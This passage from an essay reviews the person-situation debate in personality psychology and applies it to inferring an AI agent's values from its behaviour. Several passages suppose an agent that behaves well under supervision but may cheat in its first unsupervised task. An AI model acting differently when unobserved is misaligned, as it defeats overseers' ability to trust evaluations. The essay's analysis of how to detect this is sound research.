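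A questionnaire can fail to predict behaviour even if the behaviour is perfectly consistent, because people may misjudge themselves or give flattering answers. Correlations between one behaviour and another, such as Hartshorne and May's .23 and Newcomb's .14, are therefore more relevant to inferring values from behaviour. They are no higher than the correlations between questionnaires and behaviour, which is a problem for reward inference.

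Many psychologists took the book as an attempt to abolish their field. Mischel recalls a student telling him that a state licensing exam had asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. In 2004 he still defended the book's rejection of broad traits, which he considered too crude to describe how finely people discriminate between situations. But he had never denied that individuals differ, and he thought it futile to argue over whether persons or situations explain more of the variance. He objected that researchers had treated the situation as noise instead of asking what it meant to the person in it.

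### Sixty-three students at Carleton College

In earlier studies, psychologists may have grouped behaviours that the people they studied did not think belonged together, which could explain the results. For *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982), Mischel and Philip Peake therefore asked students at Carleton College, in Minnesota, which behaviours counted as conscientious there. They then observed 63 students repeatedly on 19 measures, such as attending class, handing in assignments on time and keeping a tidy room.

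The average correlation between single observations was .29 for two occasions in the same situation and .08 for different situations. Averaging each student's repeated observations of the same behaviour raised the correlation within a situation to .65, but the correlation between situations only to .13. With these averaged scores, two students have a 73% chance of keeping their order when the situation recurs and a 54% chance when it changes.

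These figures make it hard to blame the low consistency on careless measurement, since unreliable scores could not have reached .65 within a situation. A standard correction for the remaining unreliability divides .13 by .65, which gives about .20. That is still a weak relation. (Defenders of broad traits answer that the averages should run over many different situations too, and Mischel himself later returned to the data in search of stable if-then patterns.)

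Mischel and Peake also asked the students how consistent they thought they were. Students who considered themselves consistent tended to behave the same way each time a given situation recurred, but their answers were unrelated to how much their behaviour varied between situations. This may explain why so many people believe in broad traits. Someone who hands in every essay on time has real evidence of being reliable, and seldom has reason to compare it with how tidy they keep their bedroom.

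### Local honesty and hurried seminarians

Philosophers came to this literature through ethics, where many follow Aristotle in thinking of a virtue as a trait that shows itself even when circumstances make it difficult. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999) that there was no good evidence that people have such traits. John Doris makes a more moderate case in *Character and Consistency* (2002). He grants that people may have "local" traits, which are stable over time but confined to particular situations. A person might be consistently helpful in one situation and consistently unhelpful in another that looks much the same. Doris denies that these dispositions add up to the "global" traits that words like "honest" and "compassionate" suggest.

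By Doris's standard, someone with a trait such as honesty can sometimes fail to show it, but must show it with a probability markedly above chance, including in some situations that make this difficult. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a trait in situations where almost everyone behaves well. For example, a hundred tasks completed honestly under supervision are weak evidence of an agent's honesty if nearly every agent would have completed them honestly. Doris also argues that people seem so consistent in daily life because their jobs, families and routines repeatedly put them in the same situations.

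John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973) is perhaps the experiment that situationists cite most often. Darley and Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Half were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who thought they were just on time and 10% of those who thought they were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and the students' kind of religious commitment did not predict who would stop.

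One reason to be careful with this result is that the experiment had only 40 students in three groups, so the 10% figure rests on about ten people. Another is that small experiments from this period are not very trustworthy. According to Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, a project that tried to repeat a representative sample of published studies succeeded with only a quarter of those from social psychology. That rate is for the field, so it doesn't tell us whether this experiment would replicate.

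The hurried students' behaviour also looks more like a conflict between two obligations than an absence of compassion. Somebody was waiting for them, and they had promised to come. Batson and other colleagues tested this explanation in 1978 and found that hurry made much less difference when students believed that nothing important depended on their arrival.

Reward inference can easily account for such conflicts. With $\beta$ at 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts the drop from 63% to 10% if being late made stopping worse by about 2.7 units of reward and the value of helping the man stayed the same. Doris could reply that compassion which gives way to a few minutes' lateness is hardly the robust virtue that Aristotle had in mind. Both views could be right, because a reward function can be stable and still include only a fairly small penalty for abandoning a stranger.

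### Are situational effects larger?

For a long time, situationists compared a trait's correlation of .30 or .40 with famous experiments in which a small change in circumstances seemed to transform behaviour. But the experimenters had reported percentages and differences between groups, which nobody could compare directly with a correlation. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted some of the most famous results. *The Person-Situation Debate*, Funder's textbook chapter, gives the converted figures (the signs, which only show direction, are left out here):

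| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for misleading someone | Change of attitude | .36 |
| Hurry | Helping | .39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | .38 |
| Isolation of the victim | Obedience | .42 |
| Closeness of the authority figure | Obedience | .36 |

So the well-known effects of situations are about as large as the supposedly weak effects of traits. They are also larger than the typical effect of a situation, which a later review of social psychology experiments put at .21. For comparison, the chapter reports a correlation of −.34 between a weather station's altitude and its average temperature, and altitude is clearly relevant to temperature.

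This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a correlation of .40 is negligible for a trait but overwhelming for a situation. It also undermines the claim that behaviour varies more because of situations than because of differences between people, which Doris lists among situationism's central commitments. Doris objects that Funder and Ozer attack a caricature, since no situationist he knows of believes that situations determine behaviour almost completely.

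However, the conversion does little to show that people are consistent. Funder and Ozer established that .40 is a respectable correlation, but behaviour in different situations at Carleton correlated at .13. A reader can accept every number in the table and still think that behaviour in one situation is a poor guide to behaviour in another.

### Why group averages don't settle the matter

The seminary experiment cannot show whether people keep their rank order in helpfulness, because each student made the walk only once. If 100 seminarians had made it twice, first with time to spare and then late, 63 might have stopped on the first walk and 10 on the second. Those ten might all be among the 63, which would mean that hurry made helping harder for everyone and only the most helpful still stopped. They might instead all be among the 37 who had walked past the first time, which would partly reverse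 the order. The percentages, and so the apparent effect of hurry, would be the same in both cases.

The correlation between the two walks would be .26 in the first case and −.43 in the second. The highest possible value is .26, even though the first case preserves the students' order almost as well as possible. This is because the 53 students who stopped only when they had time count as changing their behaviour, although hurry affected them in the direction anyone would expect. Yes-or-no measures of two acts cannot have a high positive correlation when one act is common and the other is rare.

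Defenders of traits have a fair objection to some of the low correlations. If most children will falsely raise a vocabulary score and few will pocket a dime, the correlation between the two must be modest even if every child has a fixed place on a single scale of honesty. Hartshorne and May reduced this problem where they could by recording how much a child cheated, but the dime test could only record whether a child took the dime. The objection is weaker against Mischel and Peake's results from Carleton, because they averaged repeated observations.

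### When is it the same situation?

A recent study of cheating found much more consistency than Hartshorne and May did. Isabel Thielmann and three colleagues gave 1,916 people three different tasks, up to three years apart. In each task, a particular answer earned a reward, and no one could check whether it was true. According to the abstract in the University of Marburg's *New publication on the consistency of dishonest behavior in structurally comparable situations* (2024), the researchers varied the size of the reward and offered some people money and others an escape from tedious work. Dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases.

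How can researchers measure the consistency of lies that they cannot detect? Suppose an honest person wins each of two coin tosses half the time, and 40% of people lie and claim a win each time. Then 70% will claim a win on each toss. If different people lie on each occasion, independently of the first, 49% will claim two wins. If the same people lie both times, 55% will. The pattern of claims across the whole group reveals how consistent the liars are, although it cannot identify any of them for certain. (These numbers are invented, and Thielmann and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model.)

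In Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025), Thielmann argues that earlier researchers found little consistency because they compared very different situations, while her team compared situations with the same structure. Situationists can accept most of this, because they have always expected behaviour to recur when the situation does, and Thielmann herself warns against generalising too freely from one situation to another. But the results fit poorly with Doris's suspicion that even seemingly trivial changes will bring out a different disposition, since people tended to repeat their behaviour even though the tasks had different rules and incentives and were sometimes years apart.

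*Who cheats* (Keller and Kiss, 2024) found even less consistency. It measured dishonesty among Hungarian schoolchildren in two waves, and surprisingly few cheated in both. If this reflects real instability, it is a problem for situationists as well as for defenders of traits. But the low overlap may partly reflect how rare cheating was. If a fifth of the children cheated in each wave, 4% would be expected to cheat in both by chance, and the most that could do so is 20%.

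### What situationists should expect from reward inference

On the situationist view, an inferred reward should predict well when the same task recurs and poorly when the task is new. The Carleton correlations show how large the drop could be. If a student is two standard deviations more conscientious than average in one situation, the best linear prediction is 1.3 standard deviations above average when that situation recurs, but only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in a different situation. In the different situation, predicting the average would be almost as accurate as using the student's record.

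A situationist would therefore expect the agent that has completed a hundred supervised tasks without misbehaving to behave well in the next supervised one. To predict what it will do in its first unsupervised task, they would rather have a few observations of other agents working unsupervised than another hundred supervised tasks in which this agent behaved well.

IRL researchers could reply that the same reward function can produce different behaviour when incentives or beliefs differ. A child who copies from the answer key and leaves the dime may care about marks but not money, or may think teachers are more likely to notice a missing dime than a copied answer.

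This reply can fit any pattern of behaviour after the fact. An observer could explain the vocabulary test by giving the child a value for marks, the dime by adding a value for money, and the party games by adding a value for winning. These values would fit everything the child has done, but they would be little more than a list of what happened. To answer the situationist, the observer would have to infer a few values from some of the tests and then predict what the same child does in a different kind of test. Hartshorne and May never attempted this, and their correlations cannot show whether it would have worked. Such predictions may also be harder for the goal-directed behaviour that interests IRL researchers. *The Person-Situation Debate* reports that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly someone talks, tends to be consistent across situations, while behaviour aimed at a goal depends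 more on the circumstances.

However, situationists don't fully explain which situations count as the same. May argued that habits transfer where situations have elements in common, but he gave no rule for deciding which elements matter. A change of task and reward made little difference to Thielmann's participants, while being a few minutes late mattered to the seminarians. An agent's unsupervised task might differ from its supervised ones only in the supervisor's absence, and a situationist who had never seen such agents unsupervised could not say in advance whether that made it a new task.

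## The case for broad traits: what averages predict

Defenders of broad traits can accept every low correlation that Mischel collected. They usually reply that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. One exam question is a poor guide to how much history a student knows, and what a child does about one dime is no better a guide to the child's general honesty.

Seymour Epstein, the psychologist best known for this reply, argued that single acts are "too unreliable and too narrow in scope" to measure a trait. Repeating the same test solves only the first problem. A child who slept badly may peep today but not tomorrow, and repeated tests would average out the bad night. Another child may keep every dime because the family is short of money, yet never copy an answer. Repeating the dime test would not reveal this, so researchers would have to test the child in other kinds of situation.

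Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, credit Epstein with showing in 1979 that measurements of several kinds of response become more reliable when researchers average over more occasions. Like the situationists, Epstein thought behaviour was often so specific to its situation that a study of one situation would tend not to replicate or generalise, however statistically significant its result. That criticism applies to the study of hurried seminarians as much as to any test of honesty.

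### How weak correlations add up

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the benefit of averaging. Suppose researchers observe people in $k$ situations, and behaviour in any two of them correlates at $r$ on average. The reliability of each person's average is then

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Reliability here means the expected correlation between this average and an average over $k$ other situations of the same general sort. It rises with $k$ because a person's lasting tendency affects every observation, while the influences specific to each situation differ and partly cancel out.

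Averaging over situations can turn a correlation that looks negligible into one that most psychologists would be very pleased with. If $r$ is .15, close to what Newcomb found at the summer camp, the reliability of the average is about .64 over 10 situations (1.5/2.35) and about .82 over 25 (3.75/4.6).

The formula applies even to Mischel and Peake's results. Their 19 measures of conscientiousness at Carleton correlated at only .13 across situations. But an average over all 19 should correlate at about .74 with an average over 19 similar measures, so any two students would rank in the same order on both averages about three times in four. A defender of traits can fairly say that the average of Mischel and Peake's measures was a decent measure of general conscientiousness.

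### Why the next act stays hard to predict

The Spearman-Brown formula compares one average with another. Someone who wants to know what a person will do *next* needs the correlation between an average of $k$ acts and one new act in a new situation, which is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r$ at .15, the two predictions come apart quickly. The percentages are the chances that two people keep their order, from Dunlap's formula:

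| Situations averaged | Predicting another such average | Predicting one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .15 (55%) | .15 (55%) |
| 10 | .64 (72%) | .31 (60%) |
| 25 | .82 (80%) | .35 (61%) |
| 100 | .95 (90%) | .38 (62%) |
| No limit | 1 (100%) | .39 (63%) |

The values in the right-hand column cannot exceed $\sqrt{.15}$, or about .39. An observer with unlimited data would know each person's general tendency exactly, but that tendency accounts for only 15% of the variation in any single act. The other 85% is specific to the new occasion, so records of other situations can't predict it.

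The agent with a hundred clean tasks is in a worse position than the table suggests, because the table assumes a hundred *different* situations. All of the agent's tasks had a supervisor. The correlations between single observations at Carleton, .29 within a situation and .08 between situations, give an idea of how much this matters. For a hundred observations in one situation, the correlation with one act in a different situation is

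$$\frac{.08\sqrt{100}}{\sqrt{1 + 99 \times .29}} \approx .15$$

If the observer instead spreads the hundred observations over a hundred situations, .08 replaces .29 and the correlation rises to .27. The same algebra covers the prediction of averages:

| A hundred observations | Predicting one act in a new situation | Predicting an average over a hundred new situations |
|---|---|---|
| All in one situation | .15 | .49 |
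| Each in a different situation | .27 | .90 |

So for anyone inferring values from behaviour, variety is worth a lot more than volume. (Agents may of course differ from Carleton students, and the figures would change with the correlations.)

### Two alarms a day for six weeks

Diener and Larsen gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day. At each alarm, students rated how they felt at that moment on 41 scales and noted what they were doing. Over six weeks they completed 3,512 reports, about 84 each.

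The researchers then compared situations that they had picked for being unlike each other: talking with people and being alone, novel and typical situations, work and recreation. Here are some of the correlations between work and recreation, corrected for unreliable measurement:

| Response | Averages of about 28 reports | Single reports (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .98 | .67 |
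| Negative feelings | .81 | .13 |
| Positive feelings | .77 | .11 |
| Physical activity | .54 | .04 |
| Productivity | .19 | .01 |
| Feeling sociable | .01 | .00 |

Averages did far better than single reports, as Epstein would have predicted. The main exception among single reports is satisfaction with life. This is not very surprising, since it is a judgement about life as a whole and needn't change when someone goes from reading to playing football.

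The estimates for single reports are probably too low, though. Diener and Larsen got them by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse, which treats two moments at work as no more alike than one moment at work and one at play, when in fact they were more alike. If we allow for this, their reliability figures suggest a correlation between .2 and .3 for positive feelings, rather than .11. That is still low enough to support their conclusion that single responses are usually only mildly consistent.

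Averaging does not always uncover a trait, as the row for feeling sociable shows. Students differed reliably in how sociable they felt at work (their averages on odd and even days correlated at .82) and during recreation (.80). Yet how sociable a student felt at work did not predict how sociable they felt during recreation. Because both averages were already reliable, more reports would not have changed this.

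These results all rest on students' self-reports, and a student who tends to choose high numbers will look consistently cheerful. Diener and Larsen checked for this by asking students what they meant by particular numbers on the scale. After adjusting for their answers and for a tendency to describe themselves favourably, the correlation between positive feelings in the first three weeks and the last three fell only from .79 to .76.

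Diener and Larsen also found that the responses that were most stable over time tended to be the most consistent across situations, with a correlation of .81 over 32 ratings. Mischel had argued that people's behaviour is stable over time because the rewards in their surroundings stay much the same, and inconsistent across situations because people can notice when the rewards differ. Diener and Larsen reply that if stability came entirely from outside the person, it would be hard to explain why the same responses are both stable over time and consistent across situations. They suspect that some responses are under more internal control than others.

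### Personality as a distribution

Fleeson built a theory around how a person's behaviour can vary from moment to moment yet stay steady on average. In studies published in 2001, people carried handheld devices for a few weeks and rated their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on five broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Counting how often a person acted at each level of a trait gives their density distribution for that trait. On this view, an extravert's distribution for extraversion is centred higher than other people's, but the extravert still spends a fair amount of time acting like an introvert.

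A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other, and it varied as much as emotions did. Later work by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher also found that "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states" (quoted in Gori, Dewey and colleagues, 2022, *How Stable, Really?*). But people's averages in one week correlated with their averages in another at around .9, which Fleeson counts among the highest correlations in psychology.

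The Spearman-Brown formula explains how the two findings are consistent. If people report five times a day, a weekly average contains 35 reports, and averages of 35 reports will correlate at .9 even if single reports correlate at only about .2. The .9 depends partly on the number of reports averaged, which is why Diener and Larsen warn against comparing correlations from studies that average over different numbers of occasions.

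More recent figures are slightly more favourable to traits. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 48 to 58% of the variation in momentary reports on the five traits. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021) found that they accounted for 54 to 67% of the variation in experiences, such as feeling nervous, but only 31 to 55% of the variation in behaviours.

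Those shares are also the correlations to expect between two randomly chosen reports from the same person, and they are far above the .08 at Carleton. One likely reason is that a rating such as "I was talkative just now" already summarises many small acts, whereas handing in an essay is a single act. Diener and Larsen similarly point out that people who rate others average many acts in their heads. Ratings of how angry and defiant delinquents were showed moderate consistency across settings, at .52, while a study of punctuality that recorded single arrivals found only a little consistency.

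### Do people just live in stable situations?

Doris suspected that people seem consistent because their jobs and families keep returning them to the same situations. Fleeson's 2001 results can't rule this out. If one person works in a call centre and another in an archive, the first will talk more every week, and their averages will be stable even if each would talk as much as the other did after swapping jobs.

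Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, brought 97 people into a laboratory for 20 one-hour sessions, so that the researchers, rather than the participants' own lives, determined the situations. To check whether the wide variation in earlier studies existed only in people's descriptions of themselves, 183 observers also rated what the participants did.

The main features of each person's distribution were still highly consistent, with correlations of about .80. Fleeson and Law conclude that the consistency came from the people. The observers also confirmed that most of the variation was within individuals, so the participants did change from one occasion to the next. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a similar laboratory study in which two observers rated each participant during 22 activities, including bingo, Twister, telling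 embarrassing stories and discussing dilemmas in medical ethics.

This is a strong answer to Doris's suspicion about averages, but it does less to address his doubts about honesty or courage, because someone can be reliably more outgoing than others over 20 hours in a laboratory without being reliably brave on the particular occasion that requires it.

Some people may also be easier to predict than others. Diener and Larsen found that students whose responses changed little between one pair of situations tended to change little between other pairs. Xi's master's thesis, *Consistent Across Situations?* (2023), also found that some people behave more consistently than others. People's degree of consistency was similar from one situation to another for extraversion and neuroticism, but not for agreeableness and conscientiousness, the traits nearest to honesty. So a person who has long been steady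 in one situation may not be steady elsewhere.

### From small acts to marriages and careers

If traits predict average behaviour well, they should also help predict outcomes that depend on thousands of small acts, such as whether a marriage lasts. Fleeson counts traits among the best predictors of happiness, success in career and marriage, and even length of life. Funder cites two large reviews of such findings as proof that the effects matter.

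In 2019 Christopher Soto retested 78 published links between the five broad traits and life outcomes, typically with about 1,500 people per sample. He found a statistically significant result in the expected direction in 87% of the attempts, and the effects were typically 77% as large as the original ones. That replication rate is much higher than in the project mentioned earlier, where a quarter of the social psychology studies replicated.

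These replications are good evidence that trait questionnaires measure something lasting and consequential, but less direct evidence about whether people behave consistently across situations. Conscientious people may do well at work because they behave conscientiously everywhere, or because they do so at work and choose jobs that reward it. Soto also relied largely on surveys, so people's general view of their lives could affect how they report both their traits and their outcomes.

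### Does averaging remove the question?

Mischel and Peake did not dispute that averages are stable, but they objected that averaging hides the differences between situations. *Personality and Assessment* had asked whether a person who behaves one way in one situation will behave the same way in another, and an average over both situations cannot answer that question. If each person's behaviour varies across situations in a stable pattern, as *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* maintains, that pattern is part of their personality, and averaging removes it.

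Epstein warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and also reduce reliability, which averaging is meant to increase. Suppose a researcher averages ten measures of honesty that correlate with each other at .15, then adds ten more that are unrelated to honesty or to each other. The reliability of the average drops from .64 to about .45. To average well, a researcher has to know which acts belong together, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

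Trait theorists start from what people mean by trait words. *The Person-Situation Debate* argues that someone who calls a person friendly or conscientious is usually describing how that person acts over the long term, not predicting a single act. That knowledge is useful when choosing a roommate or an employee. An employer, for example, cares more about whether a new accountant will be careful over the next few years than about whether they will be careful on a particular day.

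This seems right about roommates, but I doubt it covers everything people use trait words for. In some of Doris's examples in *Character and Consistency*, a trait predicts or explains a single action. Brian will forget our meeting because he's absent-minded, and James stood his ground because he's brave. For claims about single actions like these, the correlation has a ceiling of .39.

Funder also argues that narrower descriptions soon stop explaining anything. Mary may be dominant at work but not at home, and at home she may decide how to spend money but not what to have for dinner. Each refinement makes the description more accurate. But if we see Mary dominate business meetings and conclude that she tends to dominate business meetings, we have learned nothing new. A broad trait lets us predict other kinds of behaviour, though with more risk of being wrong. For example, if we infer from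 a person's many friends that they are extraverted, we can also predict that they have high energy and like loud music.

Whether .39 is good enough depends on the consequences of a wrong prediction. Someone who runs the agent on thousands of varied tasks and can correct occasional cheating mostly needs to know its average behaviour, which a record drawn from many kinds of task could show very well. If a single act of cheating would be disastrous, the most useful evidence is how the agent behaves in situations similar to the one where that could happen, rather than its average across all tasks.

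## The case for stable if-then patterns

Predicting an agent's behaviour from similar situations requires knowing which situations are similar *for that agent*. One boy may lash out when an adult scolds him but stay calm when another child invites him to play. Another boy may do the reverse. If their behaviour is averaged over both situations, the two may look equally aggressive. Defenders of if-then patterns think that such differences last, and that they are as much a part of someone's personality as the average is.

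Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright looked in real children for stable patterns like those of the invented agents D, E and F.

### Five situations at a summer camp

They worked at a six-week residential camp that, as Mischel explains, treated children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. Observers watched each child, aged between 7 and 13, for an average of 167 hours. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) gives the fullest account of the theory they built on this work.

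Earlier researchers, including Newcomb, had mostly defined situations as places and activities. Shoda and his colleagues wanted to use the distinctions that people at the camp drew themselves. In a preliminary study, they asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, then picked out the phrases that qualified a description, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these phrases concerned whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child.

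The researchers then chose five situations that observers could reliably recognise: a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child; an adult warned the child; an adult gave the child "time out" from the group's activity; a peer made a friendly approach; or an adult praised the child. Observers recorded how the child responded each time, for example with verbal aggression, whining or compliance.

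Next, the researchers converted each child's rate of a behaviour into standard deviations above or below the camp's average *for that situation*. Without this step, almost every child would have seemed to have a stable pattern. If teasing makes nearly every child angrier than praise does, their raw scores will be higher for teasing than for praise both early and late in the summer. After standardising, a child who reacts just as the average child does scores zero in every situation and so shows no distinctive pattern.

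Finally, they divided the occasions into two separate samples and, for one child at a time, correlated the five scores from the first sample with the five from the second. A correlation within one child also ignores the child's overall level, so a child who is equally far above average in every situation adds nothing to the result. Only the person-by-situation interaction remains. If it were just noise, the correlations should average about zero. These are the averages that Mischel and Shoda report:

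| Behaviour | All five situations | The three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial (friendly) talk | .19 | .20 |

All the averages in the first column differ significantly from zero, as do those in the second column except for whining and prosocial talk. The second column helps show whether children differed only in how they responded to pleasant and unpleasant treatment. For aggression and compliance, they clearly differed in other ways too. But teasing was the only one of the three unpleasant situations that involved another child, so some of the stability there may come from children who treat adults and peers differently.

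### How much is a stability of .47?

Mischel and Shoda illustrate the patterns with two children. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when warned by an adult, and below average when a peer approached in a friendly way. The two samples of this child's behaviour correlated at .89. Child 28 was most aggressive when peers were friendly and not particularly aggressive after a warning, and this child's two samples correlated at .49.

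A single child's correlation is very unreliable because each profile has only five scores. Two profiles of random numbers would correlate at .49 or more about one time in five, and at .89 or more about one time in fifty. Child 28's correlation is therefore not convincing on its own, and the evidence is the average correlation across all the children.

An average of .47 means that roughly half of the variation in the shape of the children's profiles recurred. Combining both samples would make the profiles more reliable, at about .64 for verbal aggression by the Spearman-Brown formula, but still only .32 for prosocial talk. Each score also summarises many encounters, so predictions of a single outburst would be much less accurate, as they are for broad traits.

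The correlation also doesn't measure how large the patterns are. It is the same whether a child's scores depart from the norm by a lot or a little, so children could have highly stable patterns that hardly affected what they did. All the data come from one camp in one summer, and the children were there because of their behaviour.

The camp study refutes the claim that variation around a person's average is only error. It doesn't show that error is a small part of that variation, and Mischel says that much of it is random. He adds that, as usual, a child's aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict aggression in another. Some of the low correlations he had been collecting since the 1960s may come from stable if-then patterns, because people who each have a distinctive pattern cannot also keep the same rank order in every situation.

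Mischel and Shoda also went back to the 63 students at Carleton, whose conscientiousness had correlated weakly across situations. The pattern of conscientiousness across situations had an average stability of nearly .5 among students who considered themselves consistent, but negligible stability among those who considered themselves inconsistent. Mischel and Shoda conclude that people who feel consistent are noticing a real pattern that psychologists had failed to measure.

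This evidence is less independent than it looks. The students who felt consistent also behaved more stably within each situation, and if a student's score in each situation is stable, the differences between those scores will tend to be stable too. The reanalysis also suggests that many students had no stable pattern. *Idiographic Traits*, a later article on modelling one person at a time, similarly reports that people have their own personality structures, which change with the situation, but that only some people's structures are consistent over the years.

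### A network instead of a trait

Mischel and Shoda's theory of a cognitive-affective personality system offers an explanation of why someone might react worse to kindness than to a scolding. The system contains five kinds of mental unit: ways of interpreting events, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans a person can draw on. Features of a situation activate some of these units, which activate or inhibit others, and this process produces behaviour.

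In one of their examples, someone is waiting for the results of medical tests. Certain details of the situation make them see it as a threat to their health. This makes them anxious, and the anxiety makes them look for further signs of danger, which strengthens the sense of threat. They come to believe that the matter is out of their control and expect the worst, and these expectations, together with the anxiety, trigger defensive plans. A person with different connections between the same units might stay calm in the same situation.

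When the situation changes, different units become active and the person behaves differently, but the connections between the units stay the same. Mischel and Shoda describe a woman who gets irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man who likes to be left alone and gets irritated when people tell him personal stories. She is irritable only where conversation is rare, and he is irritable only where it is frequent, yet they could easily have the same score for general irritability.

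To check that such a system would behave as they expected, Mischel and Shoda simulated 100 individuals who differed only in how strongly their units were connected, and exposed each of them to 15 situations. The simulated individuals' patterns had an average stability of .66. That number is not evidence about people, since it depends on how much randomness the programmer puts in. A more interesting result is that some individuals scored higher than others on average, across all the situations, even though no unit in the program represented a general disposition. Broad traits and if-then patterns could both be products of the same network, which would explain why the evidence for each is reasonably good. (Some AI researchers picture a trained network's values in a similar way, as many influences that particular contexts activate, a view known as shard theory.)

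In reward inference terms, only the goals and values in this system count as part of the reward. The interpretations and expectations are beliefs, and the skills and plans are part of what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. A stable pattern of behaviour may therefore come from any of these parts. Child 28 might dislike company, or might suspect that a friendly approach is the start of a prank. Both explanations fit the summer's observations, but they predict different behaviour once the child learns to trust the others.

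### The woodwork room and the warning

An if-then pattern defined by places is of little use for predicting behaviour elsewhere. A psychologist may learn that a boy is aggressive in a camp's woodwork room and peaceful in its dining hall, but this is little help in predicting how he will behave at a school that has neither. Mischel and Shoda argue that patterns defined by psychological features, such as being warned by an adult or teased by a peer, should generalise better because these features occur in many kinds of place.

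Recording only where a behaviour happens can also make a stable pattern look unstable. Suppose a boy responds aggressively to half of the warnings he gets and a tenth of the praise. In a woodwork room where a strict counsellor gives three warnings for every word of praise, he will be aggressive in 40% of these encounters. If a kinder counsellor takes over and reverses the ratio, the figure drops to 20%. A psychologist who recorded only the place would conclude that the boy's behaviour there is unstable. Recording the warnings and praise as well would show that he still responds to each as he did before.

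Mischel and Shoda, unlike May, offer a rule for deciding which features of a situation count. Researchers should use the features that matter to the people they are studying. Mischel and Shoda warn that if the features matter only to the researcher, behaviour across them will look meaningless. The rule is sensible, but it makes a failure to find if-then patterns hard to interpret, because a believer in such patterns can always say that the researcher chose the wrong features.

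In *Situational similarity and personality predict behavioral consistency*, Sherman, Nave and Funder (2010) tested the idea in ordinary life. On four occasions over four weeks, 202 students described a situation from the previous day and rated both its psychological features and their own behaviour in it. Independent judges also rated the situations from the written descriptions. The more similar a student's situations were, the more consistently the student behaved, and similarity predicted consistency better when it was based on the student's ratings than on the judges' ratings.

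That fits the theory, in which situations affect behaviour through what they mean to the person. It also fits a more mundane explanation, that students who rate things out of habit will describe both their situations and their behaviour in much the same terms every week. The judges' ratings partly guard against this, though the judges knew only what the students chose to write down. Sherman and colleagues' findings also give Doris some support, since each student's four situations resembled one another more than they resembled other students' situations. But personality predicted consistency in behaviour even after the researchers controlled for how similar the situations were. The more consistent students tended to describe themselves as calm, conservative and ethically consistent.

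A person may also respond alike to two similar situations merely because of a broad trait. For example, someone who is always first on the dance floor at conference dinners might dance everywhere. In *Distinguishing simple and residual consistencies in functionally equivalent and non-equivalent situations*, Horstmann, Rauthmann and colleagues (2021) subtracted what each person's trait score would predict and checked whether the remainder was consistent across situations. They ran four studies with 671 people, two using written scenarios and two using reports from daily life. The consistency of the remainder varied with how equivalent the situations were, and they conclude that people respond to equivalent situations in consistent ways that their traits don't account for. People whose remainders were consistent for one trait were only slightly more likely to be consistent for another.

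### The same traffic jam

*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* distinguishes *contact*, the situation someone is actually in, from *construal*, how they interpret it. In its example, two commuters sit in the same traffic jam, one fuming and the other enjoying the music. Most studies of daily life mix contact with construal, so a person who often reports stressful situations may have a stressful life or a gloomy outlook.

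The researchers compared a setting in which contact hardly varied with one in which it varied freely. In the first, small groups of strangers met online once a week for six weeks and followed a fixed protocol that moved from friendly topics to moral dilemmas. Since everyone met much the same situation, differences in their ratings of it should mostly reflect how each person construed it. In the second, 1,596 people in German-speaking countries sent in 72,211 reports from their daily lives. In both studies, people rated their own behaviour and how they saw the situation, including how much duty, negativity or chance of social contact it involved.

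Both studies measured 40 links between five kinds of behaviour and eight kinds of perception, such as the link between seeing a situation as positive and acting in an extraverted way. The strengths of these links correlated at .89 between the two studies, so fixing the situation changed the pattern little. The researchers take this as evidence that the links come mainly from how people construe the situation.

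The actual circumstances still mattered. The researchers tested 450 contrasts between circumstances, such as being with friends instead of alone, and in 158 of them the strength or direction of a link between how people perceived a situation and how they behaved changed significantly. A stronger sense of duty than usual went with more conscientious behaviour when people were at work, but with less when they were relaxing. Psychological features may generalise better than places do, but a sense of duty does not have a fixed effect either. An observer who recorded the feeling without the activity would average the two opposite reactions and find almost no effect.

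Most of these results describe what people in general do when they see a situation in a certain way. If-then patterns require each person to have their own links between how they see a situation and what they do. In the daily-life study, the statistical models that let these links differ between people consistently fitted best. This is encouraging, but a good fit within one set of reports does not show that a person's links will be the same next month.

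### Measuring one person's pattern

Researchers now usually express an if-then pattern as a slope, which estimates how much a person's behaviour changes when some feature of the situation increases by one step. For example, as a gathering gets more sociable, one person may become much more talkative and another only slightly more.

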